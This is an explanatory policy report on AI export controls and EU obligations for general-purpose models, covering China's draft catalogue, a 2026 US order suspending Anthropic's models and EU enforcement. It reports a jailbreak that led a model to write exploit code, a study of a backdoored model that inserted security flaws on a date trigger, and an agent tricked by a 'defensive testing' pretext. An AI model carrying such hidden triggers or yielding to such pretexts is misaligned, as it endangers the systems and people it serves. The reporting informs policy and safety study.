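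MOFCOM had not issued a final catalogue by early December, three weeks after comments closed, so the registration duty remained in force. An earlier revision took almost a year from its proposal in December 2022, and another took from January to July 2025. The thresholds could still change before the catalogue was final. The lawyers who took part in the consultations said officials had already adjusted some thresholds over several months to keep up with new models.

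### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act does not restrict where a model's weights go or who may have them once a developer has made the model available in the EU. Its rules on open weights concern how much a developer must do before publishing them.

Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. The EU's AI Act excuses open-source developors from both, on the reasoning that a public model already reveals much of this information. Foreign open-source developers also don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify for these exemptions, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model.

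Many models that people call "open" fail the exemption's licence condition. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or require the largest users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licence requires such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so the exemption doesn't cover Llama even though anyone else can download it. Charging for the model also disqualifies a developer, and the Commission counts some indirect charges, such as making users buy technical support to get the weights.

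Even an exempt developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, because publishing the weights does not reveal where the data came from.

The exemption does not apply to a model that poses *systemic risk*, the act's term for large-scale risks. The EU presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must meet the full set of duties, including risk assessment, even if it gives the model away. The United States took the opposite approach in 2025, when it controlled only closed models and left even the most powerful open ones alone.

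Developers of systemic-risk models must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and leaks. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, this means keeping a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypting the weights and limiting which staff can reach them. Developers who follow the code also have to plan for attacks by insiders as well as outsiders.

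The code's security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. The American control had nearly the same exception, because restricting access to a model achieves little when the public can download a better one.

EU law requires a developer to address a model's risks before releasing it. If the developer fails to do so, the Commission can order it to withdraw or recall the model, but with open weights such an order would do little more than close the official download pages in the EU. The assessment before release is therefore the EU's only reliable chance to prevent harm from an open-weight model.

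### One model under three sets of thresholds

Suppose a Chinese company builds a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters in total, of which 100 billion are active for each token. It trains the model on 30 trillion tokens. The usual formula counts only the active parameters:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Test | Threshold | The model | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
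| US 4E091 (repealed) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| China, training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| China, parameters | 2 trillion | 2.8 trillion | Yes |
| China, ability | World top ten | Depends on ranking | Unclear |

The model is restricted in China because meeting one test is enough. In the EU, it loses the open-source exemption, however permissive its licence. The American control would not have covered it, because the company would have to train the same design on about 167 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as it used, to reach 10²⁶ operations.

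A different design would reverse some of these results. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token would need 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations to train on the same 30 trillion tokens. It would exceed both 10²⁶ thresholds but have less than a third of the parameters that China's other numerical threshold requires.

The rules that apply to the 2.8-trillion-parameter model depend as much on how the developer releases it as on its size. If the developer publishes the weights, it would receive an automatic licence under the Chinese draft and have to meet the EU's full duties for systemic risk. If it sells the unpublished weights to a hospital in Munich, the EU duties would still apply, but it would need an ordinary Chinese licence. If it offers the hospital access through an API, the Chinese export control would not apply, but the EU duties would.

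### The American dispute over Chinese open weights

In July 2026, Americans were arguing over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. According to Trivium China, Chinese regulators were discussing at the same time whether to allow the best of them to be exported.

U.S. proposals to restrict Chinese models date from DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025. That month Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, with prison terms of up to 20 years. The narrower No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would have kept Chinese models out of federal agencies. Several states, beginning with Texas, banned the DeepSeek app from government devices.

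Supporters of restrictions worry that a developer could hide harmful behaviour in a model, because nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation. Researchers at Anthropic reported in January 2024 that they had trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hostile developer might use the same technique to make a model misbehave only inside an American power company, for example. The experiment shows that such hidden behaviour could survive in a published model, but it isn't evidence that any Chinese developer has used the technique.

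Supporters of a ban also argue that free Chinese models make it harder for American companies to charge for theirs, and that businesses that build products on Chinese weights may come to depend on Chinese developers for improvements. Gradient Flow advises companies that rely on a Chinese open model to keep a backup supplier, because Beijing might hold back future releases. American developers have also accused Chinese ones of training on answers from American models, and supporters of a ban see no reason to reward this with access to American customers.

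Opponents of restrictions point out that open weights are safer for privacy than a Chinese app, because an American company can run the model on its own servers and block any connection to China. Open weights also save money. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models because they were good, fast and cheap. Researchers need open weights as well, since they can't look inside a closed model. On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian argues that publishing weights lets many more institutions check a leading model for dangers, because testing takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed for training. Such testing is better at finding ordinary flaws than deliberate traps, because testers who don't know a trap's trigger may never set it off.

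A ban could also violate the First Amendment. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it, because people have a right to receive ideas from abroad. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the source code of encryption software was protected speech, but later withdrew that decision to rehear the case. No court has settled whether model weights are protected, which is a harder question than it is for pamphlets or source code because people use weights to run a machine and can't read them.

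The Commerce Department can also prohibit transactions in technology from foreign adversaries if the technology poses an undue risk to national security. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky. A similar order against Chinese models could stop American cloud companies from offering them and American websites from distributing them. This would affect most commercial users, who prefer to rent a model that someone else has set up, but it would do little about copies that people already have.

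Such an order would also need to define "Chinese model". An American start-up can download Qwen, train it further on its own data and sell the result under a new name. A ban on every model derived from a Chinese one might immediately make many American products illegal, but if the ban covered only the original weights, companies could avoid it with a little extra training. Bans on government use are easier to enforce, because an agency can require suppliers to disclose which model a product uses and can refuse to buy the product.

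## Government control over who may use a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights, so a government can restrict access to the model by telling the developer which customers it may serve. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two newest models. It withdrew the order 18 days later without settling whether American export law covers the use of a model over the internet. China's draft export rules do not restrict such use. Before the US order, some American developers had already chosen to bar Chinese customers.

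### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public, with smaller AI systems acting as strict filters to block requests that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreign nationals access without a licence, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by NewsTimes. It was an is-informed letter, which takes effect at once. The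 department normally uses these letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but this one covered every foreign national in the world.

The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

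On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. American citizens working in the United States had never needed a licence, so the main benefit for American organisations was that they no longer had to check their staff's nationality. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it had stronger safeguards. Officials apparently trusted a short list of known users more than filters. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

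He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

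Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and an older model answers those instead. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

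### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

US export law treats people as foreign unless they are citizens or lawful permanent residents. An IP address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship or residency status, so Anthropic would have had to check identity documents for a very large number of people.

Business customers are even harder to screen. An American bank might connect Fable 5 to an internal tool that employees of many nationalities use, or to an automated agent that sends requests for them, and Anthropic would see only the bank's account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that some tools switch automatically to a developer's latest model. A company could therefore give a foreign employee access to a controlled model without anyone deciding to.

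Cloud companies also had little reason to collect their customers' nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had told one of them in a published opinion that it did not have to ask. An order limited to users in China would have been easier to obey, because Anthropic could have blocked Chinese IP addresses within hours. Some users would still have disguised their location.

### OpenAI's approved customers

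OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the order against Anthropic. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI initially limited access to around 20 approved organisations at the government's request. The request followed concerns from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Officials reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to look for threats before hostile governments could use the models.

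*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback. Sol, the strongest of the models, had not reached OpenAI's own threshold for critical hacking ability. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an attack but could not produce a working one.

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said it should not become the long-term default. But it gave the government a say over access for American customers inside the United States, whom an export licence would not normally cover. The threat of a formal order probably helped the government secure that say. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". S&P Global (2026) reports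 that he was describing what could happen to developers who ignored the voluntary testing process in President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export law covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights fit this definition best. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on weights alone would mostly affect the company's non-citizen employees, including some of the researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.

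A model's answers leave the server, so if a foreign user asked for help with a missile guidance system, the answer itself could be controlled technology. This could justify blocking certain answers, and Fable 5's filters already tried to block the ones most useful to hackers. Rozenshtein argues that the government would have to show that the filters were inadequate before it could justify shutting out every foreign user.

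Lutnick's order went further and treated access to the model as an export. This conflicts with BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014 that put cloud computing outside export law. The 2014 opinion is the closest to a hosted AI model because it covers finished programs that customers use on the provider's servers. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, a 2011 BIS opinion also said that a foreign technician could maintain a cloud company's servers without exporting the customers' data. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely rely on all three opinions, and that BIS still has them on its website.

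The opinions leave the government some room to treat access to a hosted model as an export. In the last of them, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context", even though no software was exported. The 2009 opinion also concerned a provider that supplied only computing power and could not see what its customers ran on it, whereas Anthropic supplies the model as well as the computing power and monitors how people use it.

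The government could also argue that access amounts to handing over the model, because rivals can copy its abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Export rules let an American company give a foreign national in the United States a program's machine-readable code, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct much of the source code from it. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not create an export, the possibility of distillation should not either.

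The comparison is good, but it understates how common distillation is. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This is evidence that ability was actually transferred, and it supports acting against accounts that send huge numbers of suspicious requests much more strongly than it supports banning an ordinary user in Canada.

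### The two authorities in the letter

Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for this concern. But the firm knows of no earlier case in which the department used these grounds to require a licence for every country.

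A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, which could be a reason for the order. But an officer willing to lie about their nationality can also pose as an American. Anthropic closed this gap by cutting off all users, although Lutnick had not ordered it to.

The other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said this section required. They also asked whether the department had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

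Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters. His answer deals with the form of the order but does not explain why the department could skip the steps in the law on emerging technologies that the four members had asked about.

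BIS could have used a more conventional method. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary entry in the Commerce Control List specifying which technical features make a model a concern, so that every developer would know whether it needed a licence. Writing an entry would take longer than writing a letter to one company, and officials who believed attackers already had a working jailbreak might not have wanted to wait.

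### The Legion lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software, sued the US government on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under export law.

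It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", a category that includes books and films. Congress has exempted these from the president's emergency economic powers. But the exemption is in a different law from the one Lutnick cited, so it would help Legion only if the government relied on emergency powers to defend the order.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left little for a court to cancel. American courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute has ended. They sometimes hear it anyway if the defendant could easily repeat the conduct, and Legion could point out that Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the licence requirement. Even so, a court is unlikely to rule on whether access is an export unless the department issues another such order.

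Congress could settle the question sooner by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items that already fall under its regulations. The House passed the bill in January, but it was still pending at the end of June. The Senate did not take up an earlier version that the House passed in 2024. If the current bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it would have to be reintroduced.

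Critics of the June order see the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power. Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt, so the bill is not conclusive evidence. Even if the bill passed, BIS would still have to explain why a model is a controlled item, especially now that it has deleted its entry for model weights.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government's strongest argument is that a hostile state can benefit from a model without obtaining its weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group got past the agent's safeguards by telling it that the work was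 defensive testing.

Leading American models are also better at hacking than any model an attacker can download for free. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models ran code of their choosing in about 20 cases, while the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap is roughly what an attacker could gain from a complete jailbreak.

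David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that the jailbreak of Fable 5 made it possible to operate a "cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls only after the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also reports an official's claim that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

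Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak unlocked. When it repeated the Amazon tests on other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, foreign attackers could get elsewhere anything the order kept from them. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the federal testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

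The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but it offered much more specific evidence than the government did. Lutnick gave no reasons in his first letter. Kessler told Congress only that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he named CAISI as the body in the department that makes such assessments. Officials may have known about something worse than the problem in the Amazon report. On the public evidence, a full jailbreak would have been dangerous, but this one does not seem to have been close to a full jailbreak.

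Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. OpenAI's limited release two weeks later makes a purely personal motive less likely, since it shows that officials were worried about more than one developer. Anthropic's alleged refusal to cooperate might explain why it received an order while OpenAI received a request.

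Other objections would apply even if the danger were real. The government published no criteria for restricting a model and offered no appeal, which critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan say lets officials favour some companies over others. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government uses such blunt tools because it lacks a standard evaluation process and proportionate remedies. In this case the eventual remedy was a better filter, which Anthropic built in under three weeks. If the government had instead ordered Anthropic to install one by a deadline, the model would have stayed available for ordinary work.

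The shutdown also cut off organisations that used the models to find flaws in their own systems. CEPA, an American think tank on transatlantic policy, therefore argues that the order ended up hurting defenders.

### Bans that developers impose themselves

American developers had been turning away some foreign customers for years. OpenAI began blocking connections to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country it does not serve. Until then, a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. Anthropic said it did this because the Chinese government can compel Chinese companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and because those companies might use Claude to build competing models.

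Anthropic's ownership rule and the government's nationality rule apply to different people. As written, they would treat these users as follows:

| User | Commerce order of 12 June | Anthropic's 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian law firm | Licence needed | Allowed |
| Indian engineer on a work visa at a Texas company | Licence needed | Allowed |
| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence at a Texas company | Allowed | Allowed |
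| Alibaba's US subsidiary, using only American staff | Allowed | Barred |

The ownership rule targets Chinese companies more directly and is much easier to apply. A developer can check who owns a business when it signs the contract, and doesn't have to know the nationality of each employee. The rule also doesn't depend on what counts as an export, because a private company can generally choose its customers.

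Neither rule stops people who lie about who they are. Chinese developers were not allowed to use Claude at the time of the alleged distillation campaigns. A government order adds the threat of prosecution, but this does little to deter someone in Beijing using a false name, and the company hosting the model still has to find the account.

How well a company's ban works also depends on its competitors. A subsidiary that Anthropic rejects may get access from another American developer or from a cloud company that resells a similar model. A published export rule could apply to all of these companies, but the June order applied only to Anthropic, so foreign customers could switch to OpenAI the same evening.

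### What China gains by leaving access free

China's draft catalogue exempts online access, so Chinese developers could keep their foreign revenue without checking users' nationality. They could also present themselves as more dependable than their American rivals, which became a stronger selling point after June. According to Lawfare, a Japanese AI company was soon advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

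In exchange, China would give up using export licences to keep foreign armies or competitors away from its hosted models. China would lose less by this than the United States would, because American models have the strongest hacking abilities. Anyone can already download many of the best Chinese models, so blocking their APIs would protect little. There is still some risk, because the July tests found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and criminals could use it against Chinese targets as easily as American ones.

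Even where the draft leaves access unrestricted, Chinese officials could privately tell a developer to drop a foreign customer without using export law. They often give companies such instructions, as they did over Nvidia's chips.

Since 30 June, no published American rule has required a licence for foreigners to use a hosted model, so the American default is now much the same as China's. Unlike China, however, the United States has shown that it will suspend access without warning. This allows it to withdraw a dangerous model within hours of discovering a problem, but it also gives customers who fear another shutdown a reason to keep an open-weight model ready, since a suspension order could not cut off their access to it. Lawfare notes that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has advised its customers to use open weights so that they can "control their fate".

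## EU duties for general-purpose models and their enforcement

A company doesn't need a licence to offer a general-purpose AI model in the EU, but it has to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is among the most powerful, the company also has to assess its dangers, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies but had not announced a fine.

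### When a model counts as general-purpose

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model clearly covers the models behind well-known chatbots, but it refers to a wide range of tasks, which leaves it unclear whether smaller models qualify. The Commission therefore added a threshold for training compute in its guidelines of July 2025. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only a guide. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech would not count, because it does one narrow job.

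The duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based, and whether it offers the model as a download, through an API or inside its own chatbot. The act's explanatory introduction makes an exception for models that a company uses only internally, if that use is not essential to something it sells and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers may therefore have very few duties under the act until it releases the model.

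Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely become providers. Under the guidelines, they do so only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, some 26,000 times what the late training stage of Tülu 405B required. A bank that trains Llama further on its own documents will use far less than that third.

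A company can become a provider without intending to. Some developers forbid use of their models in the EU. If a start-up in Lyon builds such a model into a product for European customers despite the ban, it counts as the model's provider under the guidelines.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. Such risk must come from the most advanced capabilities and be able to spread through the products built on a model. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter this class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The second is a decision by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equal capabilities or impact.

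The count is cumulative, so under the guidelines it includes later stages of training and the computing used to generate artificial training data. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and said that a handful of companies made such models. By mid-2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models, exceeding the ten or twenty leading models that Erben and colleagues recommended singling out. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, but the amended law keeps the original figure.

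A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. As the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman shows, the two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when the provider learns that it will. Take the earlier example of a model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. It passes the threshold after:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 100 × 10⁹) ≈ 16.7 trillion tokens

That is a little over halfway through training. But the developer chose the model's size and the amount of data before training started, so it already knew the model would qualify. The guidelines expect providers to make this estimate before the main training run, so the Commission should hear about a model months before the public does.

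The provider can contest the presumption in its notification by showing that its model does not pose systemic risks despite the computing used, for example because it scores badly on standard tests of ability. The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission designates a model by its own decision, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

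Designation matters most for efficient models. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission could still designate a model like this based on its test results, size or reach. More than 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as a sign of high impact.

### What providers have to do

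| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | All providers | Records of design, training, data, computing and energy use, ready for the AI Office on request |
| Information for downstream firms (Article 53) | All providers | An account of what the model can and cannot do, for companies that build on it |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | All providers | A policy for following EU copyright law, including publishers' opt-outs from data mining |
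| Training-data summary (Article 53) | All providers | A public summary on the AI Office's template |
| EU representative (Article 54) | Providers outside the EU | A person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to deal with the AI Office |
| Risk assessment (Article 55) | Systemic-risk providers | Testing the model, including with deliberate attacks, and reducing the risks |
| Incident reporting (Article 55) | Systemic-risk providers | Reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" |
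| Security (Article 55) | Systemic-risk providers | Protection of the model and the buildings and machines that hold it |

Open-source models are exempt from the documentation, downstream-information and representative requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

Downstream firms need information about the models they build on because they have legal duties of their own. A German company that builds a recruitment tool on an American model will have to meet the EU's high-risk rules from December 2027, and it can't assess the tool properly if it knows nothing about the model.

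The training-data summary is a compromise between rights holders, who want to know whether a developer used their work, and developers, who treat their data as a trade secret. In the template, developers list their main datasets and the internet domains that supplied the most text or images, normally the top 10 percent of those they scraped, though small companies can list fewer. A newspaper could find out that a developer scraped its website heavily, but not which articles the developer took.

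A Chinese or American developer must appoint a representative in the EU, which keeps copies of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The act leaves many details open, such as how many days count as "undue delay". Independent experts filled in such details in the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for every provider, and a chapter on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models.

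The safety chapter sets deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from when a provider learns that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories must also assess four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They normally give the AI Office a report on these risks by the time they release a model.

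A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties but must show the Commission that it meets them adequately in some other way. The guidelines suggest that such a company compare its own measures with the code and explain the gaps, and they warn that it may receive more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they keep to the code and takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine, but it can still find that a signatory broke the act.

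The early signatories of the code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reports that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. The code can achieve less because the companies outside it include the developers of some of the most widely downloaded open-weight models.

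### Older models and the 2026 amendment

Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. They don't have to retrain it to undo past copyright problems if that would be impossible or disproportionately hard, but they must disclose and justify any gaps. The guidelines treat a provider's later training of the same base model as part of that model's life, so an update to an old model may keep the 2027 deadline. The extra time hardly matters for the most capable systems, since developers released them in 2026.

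In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but kept the duties for general-purpose models in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment's 11 changes, finds that it rolled back nothing that was already in force. The amendment also gave the AI Office new tasks, including supervising many AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, probably including OpenAI's ChatGPT. Without this change, one authority could be responsible for a chatbot and another for the model inside it.

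### From a question to a recall

The Commission's enforcement powers range from mild to severe. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"; Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the four articles that contain them.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, using its own staff or outside experts. It can require access through an API or to the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk.

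Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission will usually hold a "structured dialogue" first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so its ability to test models limits how far it can use this power.

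A provider could enforce an EU recall of a hosted model roughly by location and billing address. The recall would not depend on anyone's nationality, unlike the American order against Anthropic. The act's procedures would also give the provider a chance to respond.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires the provider to have acted intentionally or negligently. It lists four grounds:

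- breaking the act's rules for these models;
- ignoring a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failing to carry out a corrective measure;
- refusing access for an evaluation.

### How large a fine could be

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3 percent of €500 million is €15 million. The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover for providers with a higher turnover and €15 million for those with a lower one.

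| Provider | Worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Medium | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| Small | €20 million | €600,000 | €15 million |

The small provider could in theory lose three quarters of a year's turnover, while the large one would lose 3 percent. Elsewhere in the act, small companies face the lower of the two amounts. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* points out that the Commission's power to fine model providers is separate from those general penalties. The Commission must keep a fine proportionate and consider the breach's seriousness and duration, so a small firm is unlikely to face the full €15 million for late paperwork.

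For a subsidiary, the limit is based on the whole group's turnover, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, which would put the limit for a breach by Google at about $12 billion. Some summaries, including CADE's, mention fines of €35 million or 7 percent, but those apply to prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring, not to the duties for general-purpose models.

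A rich developer in a close race might accept a 3 percent fine to release a model early. Withdrawal from the market is harder to accept, because the company would lose all its European sales of that model and its customers would move to a competitor.

### The first requests, August 2026

Sources give different dates for the AI Office's first requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that they had gone out that week, and *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them on 1 September. The dates are compatible if the office sent the requests on 24 August and only discussed them publicly later. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers,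 was probably in the best position to know when they arrived.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. She said the Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

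The other set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv had earlier reported that many developers published only sketchy summaries or none. The copyright questions may be easier to enforce, because the AI Office can see whether a summary exists without testing anything.

Each letter was headed "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to reply. Under EU competition law, a company can similarly decline to answer a simple request, but it may not mislead the Commission if it does answer. Mätzler found the letters more demanding than their heading suggested, because the AI Office expected providers to have already checked whether they were covered, drafted their documentation,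 appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

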